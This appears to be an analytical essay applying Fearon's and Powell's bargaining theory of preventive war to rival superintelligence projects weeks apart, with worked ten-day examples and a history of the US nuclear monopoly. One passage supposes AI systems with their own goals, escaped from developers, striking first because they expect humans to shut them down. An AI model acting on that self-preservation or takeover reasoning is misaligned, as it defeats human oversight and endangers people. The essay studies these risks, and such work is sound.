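# Preventive strike incentives when a rival superintelligence is only weeks behind

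## Leads, takeoff and the bargaining explanation of war

A preventive strike is an attack that one party makes because it expects its power relative to an opponent to fall. Historians and political scientists developed the idea for wars between states. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to races between AI projects, particularly races toward superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry that if one project reaches superintelligence shortly before another, while AI is improving very fast, the balance of power between the two may shift within days. A side that expects to lose from the shift may do better by attacking at once than by waiting, even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

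A lead is the calendar time by which one project reaches a given capability before another. If one project completes a superintelligent system on 1 March and its rival completes an equally capable one on 22 March, the first project has a lead of 21 days. The capability gap is the difference in what the two projects can do at the same moment. On 10 March, for example, the leader has a superintelligence with nine days of further improvement, while the rival's system is still twelve days short of the level the leader reached on 1 March.

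How much a lead of 21 days matters depends on how fast AI is improving during those days. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent, and it counts as fast if it lasts days to months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could make it fast. AI systems already do part of the engineering behind their successors. Better systems would do more of it, which would bring still better systems sooner, in a loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The systems could also copy themselves, so their number would grow along with their skill. The paper quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, 21 days would bring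 as much progress as about seven months at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rule out much faster rates, and how large the gap could then become is disputed.

Sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. In a race of weeks, a leader with superb weapon designs but no factories would know far more than its rival but, for now, be only slightly stronger. Its lead in capability would therefore not yet be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The rival fears that the lead will become decisive before it can catch up.

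### Why war is a puzzle

The standard account of why war is hard to explain is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the observation that wars destroy things. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and keeping what the fighting consumed. So an explanation of war has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred to war, not just that one of them expected to gain from fighting.

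In his example, two players can agree on a split of $100 and keep it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole pot with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). This is a player's war value, its chance of winning times the stakes, minus its cost of fighting. Neither player should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each at least $31 is better than war for both. These splits make up the bargaining range.

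Suppose the leader would win a war with probability p, and let cL and cR be the costs of war to the leader and the rival as fractions of the stakes. The leader's expected value from war is p − cL, and the rival's is 1 − p − cR. If both are risk-neutral, both prefer any deal that gives the leader a share between p − cL and p + cR to war. This range has width cL + cR, so it exists whenever war is costly to at least one side.

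The range of acceptable deals shifts with the odds of winning and narrows as the costs of war fall, and both effects matter for AI. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 80%, its war value in the $100 example becomes $60 and the rival's falls to zero, so the acceptable deals give the leader between $60 and $100. Peace is still possible, but on worse terms for the rival. Fearon measures costs against the value of winning, so even a very destructive war can have low costs in the model if the prize is control of the whole future. A cyberattack that disabled a competitor's data centres overnight might have low costs in absolute terms too. If war cost each side $1 instead of $20, the range in the even-odds example would shrink from $30–$70 to $49–$51. A deal would still exist, but with very little room for error.

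Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it, and that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that it would prefer a coin toss for everything to a certain half. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and thinks few such leaders have existed. The second assumption is harder to rely on for AI systems, whose goals might take unfamiliar forms. A system that valued complete control and cared nothing for partial control would refuse splits that almost any government would accept.

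The stakes must also be divisible. Fearon's example of stakes that seem indivisible is the dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. He gives such cases little weight, because parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid internal wars. Even if the prize is indivisible because only one superintelligence can end up on top, a lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of winning it and avoid the losses from fighting, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. Powell (2006) concluded more generally that indivisible stakes "should really be seen as commitment problems".

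### Two reasons why bargaining fails

That leaves the two main ways Fearon thinks rational parties can miss a deal. One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose each player in the $100 example is certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. The bargaining range is already gone once each side puts its own chances at 70% or more. Two rational parties with the same evidence ought to reach the same estimate, so if they disagree like this, at least one must know something the other does not. Fearon asks why a side with such information doesn't simply share it.

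His historical case is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Announcing this would have achieved nothing, because the Russians had no reason to believe a claim that so obviously helped Japan's bargaining position. Explaining the plan of attack in detail might have convinced them, but it would also have helped them defeat it.

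Judging relative strength would be even harder for AI projects. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that nobody knows how to convert an AI benchmark score into a chance of victory, and that AI systems have no record of past wars to judge from. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that a side might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already broken into its computers. In the 21-day case, the rival may not even know that the leader has reached superintelligence.

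The other reason is the commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side lies or miscalculates. If the rival in the $100 example has an even chance of winning today but only a 10% chance in two weeks, its war value is $30 today and minus $10 in two weeks (a tenth of $100, minus $20). Suppose the leader offers it a lasting share of $40, which is better than fighting today. In two weeks the leader could cut that share to a dollar without fear of war, because the rival would sooner accept nothing than fight. Both sides can work this out now, so the rival has little reason to trust the leader's promise, however sincerely the leader's current managers mean it.

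The leader and its rival are bargaining over influence in the years to come. If they were dividing only money, the leader could pay the rival now and settle the dispute. But the leader cannot hand over next year's influence today. It can only promise to share that influence later, and no court could enforce the promise. Fearon formalized this problem and gave a condition under which the shift in power is too large, relative to the cost of fighting, for any promise to prevent a strike.

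Commitment problems look harder to solve than information problems when a takeoff is fast. Better measurement and inspection might narrow a disagreement about who is stronger, but they would not prevent a power shift that both sides already foresee, and could make it more obvious.

### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive strikes, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, to gain the advantage of moving first. A preventive strike follows the logic of "better now than later." The opponent may have no plan to attack, but its power is rising, and the striker would rather fight today than live with the consequences. In Levy's account, pre-emptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one in the short run to avoid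 the risk of a worse one.

Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The temptation to shoot grows with how much a surprise attack improves the odds. In the $100 example, if the side that attacks first wins 65% of the time, striking first is worth $45 to either player. Each must then receive at least that much to hold back, so the bargaining range shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. At 70%, the range closes. Fearon doubts that advantages of this size have caused many wars by themselves. He found no leader reasoning in quite this way even in July 1914, when belief in the offensive was at its height.

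In the gunslingers' case both sides face the same danger, and better defences or a well-protected means of retaliation reduce it for both. In the preventive case, only the side whose relative power is declining has a motive to strike. On Fearon's analysis, it fears an attack less than the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger.

The two motives can still reinforce each other. Goldstein observes that a rising party that understands its opponent's preventive motive may expect an attack and strike first. Speed makes matters worse. Levy argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation, and that leaders who are unsure how far the shift will go treat its speed as a clue. He was writing about shifts between states that took years.

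### Which side is declining?

The leading or the trailing project may have a reason to strike, depending on whether the capability gap is narrowing or widening. With a lead of 21 days, the gap could be doing either.

Suppose first that the gap is widening. The rival is then the declining side, and its best time to attack is early. On 2 March the leader's superintelligence is a day old and has built nothing, so the rival's chances in a fight may be close to even. By 15 March the leader might have new cyberweapons, or defences the rival cannot penetrate. Levy notes that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger opponents who are pulling further ahead, because their odds of winning are already poor. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the important exception. But a rival in an AI race might not need to win a war. Levy doubts the value of a preventive strike if the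 target can rebuild within a few years, but when the lead is only 21 days, damage that took a month to repair could put the rival in front.

Now suppose that the gap is about to close. The leader has used its three weeks to gain an edge, but progress is flattening out and on 22 March the rival will have much the same system. Theft could bring that date forward. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The leader is now the declining side. Its odds will never be better, and it has to decide whether to use its advantage or lose it. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was somewhat similar, in that a stronger state attacked before a weaker one could cross a threshold of military power.

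The motive to strike could shift between the same two projects within a month, from the rival in the first week to the leader in the third. Each side's actions will also depend on its beliefs about the future, since expecting to decline is enough to create the motive.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that real governments would act on this incentive. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might fail to eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a state might run that risk if it could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country. They also report that Fearon, writing about AI thirty years after his article on war, expects countermeasures to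 protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent, which would give the declining side less to fear from waiting.

### Who the parties are

Most of this theory concerns states, but little of it depends on the parties being states. Goldstein applies it to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. In his account, the AI side could take many forms, including a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a corporation or government made up of different AIs. For him, humanity is usually the declining side, because AI keeps improving. Rendall and colleagues think both sides could be tempted to strike first, because humans might fear that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system might expect them to shut it down.

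The parties in a race between projects could equally be two companies, two governments, or two AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. The argument requires each party to have goals that conflict with the other's, enough power to do damage, and enough foresight to see the balance of power changing, but it does not require hatred or consciousness.

Fearon's bargaining model treats each state as a single actor. It sets aside wars that leaders start because others will bear the costs, though he calls these very important in practice. The model would therefore poorly fit a company whose managers stood to gain a fortune from victory while the public bore the damage. Goldstein argues that bargaining models also don't apply when one side is so much stronger, as humans are compared with ants, that it loses very little by fighting, and he restricts his own analysis to AI with roughly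 human-level power. Two superintelligences three weeks apart might be well matched on the first day but too unequal for the model to apply by the twentieth.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might also ease the commitment problem by enabling countries to make binding commitments, which states have never been able to do reliably. If two projects could build and verify such a mechanism within the 21 days, the rival in the $100 example could accept the leader's $40 without fearing that the leader would break the deal next month.

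## Fearon's model of a declining power, run over ten days

In the $100 example, the rival had little reason to trust an offer of a lasting $40, because the leader could cut that share two weeks later. To find out how large a shift in power has to be before this leads to war, Fearon extended his model of a single bargain to an endless series of them. Two sides divide the same stakes in every period. The side that is growing stronger opens each period by proposing a division, and the other side can accept it or go to war. The winner of a war controls all the stakes from then on.

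Suppose the capability gap is widening, so the leader is the rising side and the rival is the declining one. Control of everything at stake is worth 1 per period. A benefit is worth δ times as much if it arrives one period later, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. The leader's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period, then rises to p2 and stays there. Fighting imposes a one-time cost c on the rival.

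### The strike condition

If the rival fights in the first period, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and then controls everything in every period. The discounted value of that control is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), so the rival's war value is (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.

Fearon shows that if the rival waits, the leader will take a share of p2 + c(1 − δ) in every period after the shift. This is the most it can take without provoking a war, and it leaves the rival no better off than if it fought at the new odds. The leader may promise in the first period to ask for less, but it will have no reason to keep that promise in the second.

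That leaves only the first period to bargain with. The rival would still do well in a war, so the leader has a reason to be generous, and the rival can enjoy whatever it receives now before the odds change. The best bribe the leader can offer is to hand over everything it controls until the shift in power is complete. It cannot offer more than everything, and it cannot hand over later periods in advance. The most the rival can hope for from waiting is therefore 1 for the first period, plus the discounted value of its reduced share afterwards:

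1 + δ(1 − p2 − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

The rival attacks if its war value is larger than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and cancelling gives

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

which is the condition in Fearon's article. If the periods are short, δ is almost 1, so the left side is roughly the rise in the leader's chance of winning. The right side is the rival's cost of fighting multiplied by a very small number.

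The result holds even if the leader is not hostile. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, which he thinks the United States fought to keep one country from dominating the oil market. Iraq was not going to invade America, but fewer competing sellers would have meant higher oil prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

### Ten days

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the calculations are not Fearon's. Each period lasts ten days. The total stakes, meaning control in all periods together, are worth 1, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. The rival's chance of winning a war falls from 0.35 today to 0.05 in ten days. Both sides discount the future at 5% a year.

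The rival's war value is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 today. In ten days it would be 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the rival would then yield to any demand. If it waits, it can count only on what the leader gives it in the meantime. Even complete control of everything for ten days is worth only 0.05 × 10/365, or about 0.0014, compared with the 0.25 the rival would give up by waiting.

Both sides would rather agree to a lasting share for the rival between 0.25 and 0.45 than fight. The leader's war value today is 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so it would accept permanently giving up as much as 0.45 to avoid a war. But on day ten the leader can take everything without a fight, and nothing forces it to keep the deal.

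The result depends little on the discount rate and much more on how long the shift takes. For ten days of control to be worth 0.25, the rival would have to discount the future at more than 1,000% a year. At 5% a year, complete control is worth 0.25 if it lasts almost six years. A leader whose advantage took that long to arrive could keep the peace by letting the rival control everything until then.

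*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) sets out a two-period version of the commitment problem in which the same shift would not lead to war. If neither side discounts the future, the declining side fights only if the rising side's chance of winning more than doubles, and a rise from 0.65 to 0.95 is well short of that. The rising side can offer a large bribe because the first period contains half of the total value. But in a fast takeoff, nearly all the value comes after the shift, and if superintelligence makes the future much richer than the present, ten days of today's benefits are worth even less than 0.0014.

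Dividing the ten days into smaller steps doesn't help either. If the rival's chance of winning falls by three percentage points a day, it loses 0.03 by waiting one day, while all of that day's benefits are worth about 0.00014. In this model it should attack at once, although a rival that needs time to prepare its attack may do better to wait.

Fearon notes that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, it would lose no bargaining power and would not need to strike now. In the ten-day example, this would help but not enough. Suppose the rival builds a system that will certainly start a war on day ten if the leader cuts its share. The leader's war value will be 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 by then, so it will concede at most 0.15 to avoid the war, which is less than the 0.25 the rival can get by attacking today. The threat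 would be enough only if the war cost the leader at least 0.20, for example because the rival had weapons that would survive and do great damage even in defeat.

### When the cost of fighting deters a strike

Up to a point, the cost of war does little to deter the rival from attacking now, because the rival is comparing fighting now with fighting later. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also weakens the rival's threat to fight in ten days, which lets the leader leave the rival with less. These two effects nearly cancel out.

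The table gives a milder version of the example, in which the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.35 to 0.15. It leaves out the value of the ten days themselves, which is tiny.

| Cost of war to the rival | War value today | What it can keep after ten days | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
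| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the cost from 0.05 to 0.15 leaves the loss from waiting at 0.20, which is the fall in the rival's chance of winning. Beyond 0.15, the rival would no longer fight after the shift, so the leader can take everything and a higher cost can't make the rival's future any worse. Further increases reduce only the value of striking now, until at about 0.35 the strike is no longer worth making.

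In the original example, with a later chance of 0.05, the cost of war begins to matter sooner, but it deters the rival at the same point, just under 0.35. Here Fearon's inequality, taken literally, wrongly implies that the rival would attack unless war cost it some 200 times everything at stake. This happens because his formula for the leader's later demand, p2 + c(1 − δ), exceeds the whole when p2 is close to 1. The leader cannot take more than everything, so in such cases one has to set the rival's later share to zero and directly compare its payoffs from attacking and not attacking.

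A cost of 0.35 means the rival would give up more than a third of everything it could ever win in order to avoid fighting. A rival that expected nuclear retaliation might well put the cost that high, but one that planned to disable some data centres and expected little retaliation would not.

### Powell's general condition

Political scientist Robert Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) shows that the same mechanism is at work in models of coups, secessionist wars and legislation, which have little to do with preventive war. In the coup model, which comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis and a rich elite is able to overthrow it. The majority would keep taxes low to prevent this. But one period of low taxes isn't enough to buy off the elite, and the threat of a coup will end with the crisis, so the elite launches a coup while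 it can.

In each case two parties are dividing benefits that arrive over time, and neither can commit to future divisions. Each can use force to secure a certain amount for itself, at the price of destroying some of the benefits, and these amounts change as power shifts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition under which bargaining must fail. Let B be the total value of the benefits, and let M1 and M2 be what the rising and the declining side can each secure by force. Bargaining fails if

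δM1(next period) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

The left side is the shift in power during one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each rival receives what it could get by fighting.

In the ten-day example, the leader can secure 0.55 by force today and the rival 0.25, so peace saves 0.20. In ten days, the leader will be able to secure 0.85. This shift of about 0.30 is more than peace saves, so bargaining fails. The leader can't credibly promise to settle later for less than the 0.85 it could win by force, so the rival can count on at most 0.15 then, plus 0.0014 for the ten days. That total is less than the 0.25 the rival can secure by force today.

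In Fearon's version, the leader sets the terms and keeps the whole surplus, so almost any rapid shift causes war. If the leader's chance starts at 0.65, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in ten days is enough. When Powell applies his own condition to preventive war, he lets the declining side make the offers and keep the surplus, which helps offset its decline. The leader's chance would then have to rise by about 20 points in the ten-day example. The actual rise is 30 points, so the rival would attack in either case. But if a war cost each side 0.20, peace would save 0.40, and whether the rival attacked would depend on which side could set the terms.

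Powell's condition also covers pre-emptive strikes. A side that negotiates gives up the advantage of striking first and lets its opponent take it, which in effect shifts power to the opponent. If that advantage is large enough, the shift leaves Fearon's gunslingers with no bargain that both prefer to shooting.

### Bargaining over the pace of change

So far the shift in power has been outside both sides' control. But the leader decides how fast to run its own project, so it could offer the rival a slower takeoff instead of a larger share. Fearon's original article notes that a rising side may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this could prevent an attack. He suggests this is why European states that gained territory allowed their neighbours compensating gains.

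Chadefaux turned the idea into a model. Two sides bargain, and each offer divides both the benefits and the resources that affect only the odds of winning a war. The division of resources in one period determines the odds in the next. A rising side that gives up resources now can't exploit its partner later, so its partner doesn't have to trust its intentions. Chadefaux proves that in this model the two sides never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers negotiated over the missiles before all of them were ready to use. Another is the French government's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, though Germany declared war on France four days later.

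In the ten-day example, the leader could offer to keep the balance where it is by halting improvements to its system or by sharing each improvement with the rival. The rival's chance of winning would stay at 0.35, so its threat to fight would remain credible and the leader would have to keep giving it at least 0.25. Goldstein proposes a similar arrangement between humans and AI, a cap on increases in AI capabilities.

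A promise to slow down solves the problem only if the rival can check it and the leader can carry it out. If the leader secretly continued at full speed, the rival's war value would fall by 0.03 a day. Inspectors who visited once a week could find on their second visit that 0.21 of the original 0.25 had gone. The rival would need to detect a violation within a day or two and then be able to respond. Verification was easier in Cuba because missile sites, unlike improved algorithms, are visible from the air. If the rival cannot verify the pace, the leader will later prefer to break its promise, unless some other device makes it binding.

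Chadefaux's result also rests on conditions that an AI race may not meet. Bargaining can fail if one side values the future more than the other, or if there are more than two parties. With a third project close behind, a leader that stopped to reassure its rival would help that project overtake them both. Domestic politics can also make concessions too damaging to offer. In the basic model, the resources that win wars have no other use, an assumption Chadefaux admits may be restrictive. A superintelligence that can design weapons might also cure diseases, so the leader would give up much more by slowing it down than by scrapping a missile.

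A negotiated pace may also be peaceful but unfair. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory when the territory each holds today determines its military odds tomorrow. War never occurs in the model as long as the odds change smoothly with territory, even though concessions can lead to further demands. The stronger side takes territory in a series of steps, each small enough that the other would rather accept the loss than fight. This process ends in a stable division if holding more territory improves the odds only a little, but if it improves them a lot, the weaker side can lose all or almost all of its territory without a war. A leader that could control its own pace precisely might take everything from its rival in the same way.

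The smoothness matters because, if two states face each other across a mountain range, even a tiny foothold on the far side may abruptly improve the invader's odds. Finland faced a version of this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. AI may produce such jumps too, since Goldstein points out that steady increases in data and computing power can bring sudden gains in ability. One more week of training would be such a jump if it gave the leader's system the ability to disable the rival's defences. Powell shows that the size of jump needed to cause war depends again on who sets the terms. If the side demanding concessions sets them, a jump of any size can be enough. If the conceding side does, and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes,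 the jump has to be at least 25 points.

Keeping a freeze in place would be expensive too. Powell describes a separate route to war in which power doesn't shift, but deterring an attack forever costs more than fighting once. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Two AI projects that had to monitor all of each other's computers indefinitely, and stay ready to strike within a day, might also decide that fighting once would cost less.

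### Known odds, single actors and wars that settle everything

Fearon assumes that both sides know p1 and p2 and understand each other's motives. In a real race, the rival would have to guess at all of this. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such doubts make peace easier to keep. An adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy other countries. A little reassurance may then be enough to stop the adversary from attacking.

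In the ten-day example, a rival promised a lasting share of 0.45 should wait if it thinks there is at least roughly a 55% chance that the leader will keep its word. Its expected share from waiting is then 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, which matches what it expects from striking. If the leader promises only 0.25, the rival has to be almost certain. In Fearon's model, the chance that the leader keeps its word is zero, because a leader that can take everything always does. Uncertainty about the leader's character is therefore much more likely to prevent a strike when the promise is generous.

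But doubts can also disappear. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. In 1938, British officials still thought Hitler might be content with Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia, so they made concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became increasingly convinced that he was someone they would rather fight than satisfy, and this better information brought war closer. When the race lasts only weeks, a rival that was waiting because it doubted superintelligence was possible could change its mind in an afternoon.

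Powell also shows that bargaining can fail when a side is not a single actor. In his example, the faction in power decides on war, and winning would help it stay in power. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that war destroys a fifth of the stakes, each side has an even chance of winning, and a faction that loses power at home gets nothing. The managers of one project expect a 50% chance of keeping their jobs if they settle, and a 90% chance if they fight and win. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 to them, so a settlement would have to give their side 72% of the stakes to be worth as much. The other side expects 40% from war, so it will concede at most 60%. No deal is possible, even though neither project is gaining on the other and both would be better off with peace if each acted as a whole.

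The model also does not easily explain attacks by the rising side, which has every reason to keep the peace while it grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that some weak but rising states have gone to war, and they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among them. Even where the model correctly identifies the attacker, the preventive motive may not be enough to cause a war. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk a great war in 1914, but that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In his view, the preventive motive made war more likely in combination with other causes, such as private information.

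The assumption that seems least suited to AI is that war is a single lottery that settles everything. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) models war as a costly form of bargaining that continues during the fighting, and finds that fully informed states may still fight. In a race of weeks, the most likely result of a successful strike is delay. If a victory gave the rival control for a limited time and nothing afterwards, that control would have to last nearly seven years in the ten-day example to be worth the cost of 0.10. A month of control would be worth less than 0.005 of the stakes.

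Delaying the leader by a month could still be worthwhile if it put the rival in front. But if the rival's power then grew as fast as the leader's had, the rival would become the side that could not credibly promise a fair share, and the former leader would have a reason to attack.

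## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one and that their advantage would shrink once it succeeded. This gave the United States a motive to strike while the monopoly lasted. Several prominent people urged it to attack or to threaten an attack, but it never attacked.

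### Few bombs and a long war

The United States had very few nuclear weapons during its monopoly. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948, about 170 in 1949 and almost 300 in 1950. For most of this time the United States could not have used them quickly, because it stored the bombs in parts and a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. In early 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

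The United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons, but this did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. A war plan from May 1948 called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, which the planners hoped would paralyse at least half of Soviet industry. They assumed that the Soviet army would meanwhile overrun most of Western Europe. A year later, a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack on 70 cities, if it went as planned, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow its advance into Western Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted this conclusion in the next emergency war plan.

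American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, thought another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty. By July 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, though an American plane had already collected radioactive debris from the test. That estimate was almost four years late, an error nearly as long as the American monopoly.

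### Calls for a strike or an ultimatum

Groves wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to build them before it became a threat. He was unusually blunt for someone in his position. Gentile, a historian of air power, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

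People outside the government could be more direct. From October 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly to establish an international authority over atomic weapons and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He expected the threat to be enough. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School that the choice was between a war before Russia had atomic bombs, a war afterwards, and submission. He later denied having supported this policy, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, said in October 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Russians had the bomb.

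Russell and Churchill mainly wanted to bargain from strength. But a Soviet promise not to build a bomb, made under threat, would have been hard to enforce without inspectors, and the two sides had already failed to agree on inspections. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither side would make itself vulnerable in return for a promise, and the talks had effectively failed by the end of the year.

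John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union. According to a *Life* magazine article published after his death in 1957, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not bomb them today.

Scholars disagree about how close such ideas came to becoming policy. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's online archive, concludes that preventive war was never seriously considered. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), however, historian Marc Trachtenberg found that many American officers and officials thought in these terms, and that concern about a closing window continued to shape strategy into the mid-1950s. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012), a set of reviews of his later book, describes his view that the impulse toward preventive war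 was much stronger than many scholars allow. The two accounts are compatible, because an idea can be common among officers and advisers without being proposed to the president. Trachtenberg's evidence is strongest for the years after 1949, when the monopoly was over.

The Truman administration gave its fullest answer in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy. Truman ordered it on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and received it in April. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official, led the drafting. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn.

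Nitze's team considered continuing existing policy, retreating into isolation, going to war and rapidly building up Western strength, and recommended the build-up. They thought an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would not make the Soviet leadership give in, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also expected that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". They rejected preventive war but kept the option of pre-emption. If a Soviet attack was on its way, they wanted the United States to strike before it landed, if possible.

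The Truman administration soon also rejected public calls for preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that the United States might start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

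### Why Washington waited

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not strike in the first few years. It expected a long war even after using every bomb it had, so it could not hope to win with one strike. But by 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. Even so, at the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war in its basic statement of security policy.

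Soviet strength on the ground mattered for longer. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and its planners estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, though many were under strength. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but if the United States had destroyed Soviet cities, the Soviet army could have retaliated by overrunning American allies in Western Europe.

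The mistaken intelligence estimates may also have encouraged delay. If the most likely date of a Soviet bomb was 1953, a strike in 1950 or 1951 would have looked better than one in 1948, because the American arsenal was growing quickly. A leader who reasons this way can wait for the best moment and miss it. But the opportunity did not end with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet Union needed several more years to build enough bombs and bombers to do serious damage to the United States, and Washington still did not attack, although it learned of its mistake within weeks of the test.

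*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers the moral and political objections probably the most important. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made a peaceful future easier to imagine. But almost everyone who objected on principle also had a military reason to hold back, so the record of 1945–49 cannot show what American leaders would have done if they had expected an attack to succeed with few losses.

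### China, 1963–64

Later, in the early 1960s, the United States considered using force to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. By 1963 the United States had more than 28,000 nuclear warheads, while China had none and could not reach American territory. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered this.

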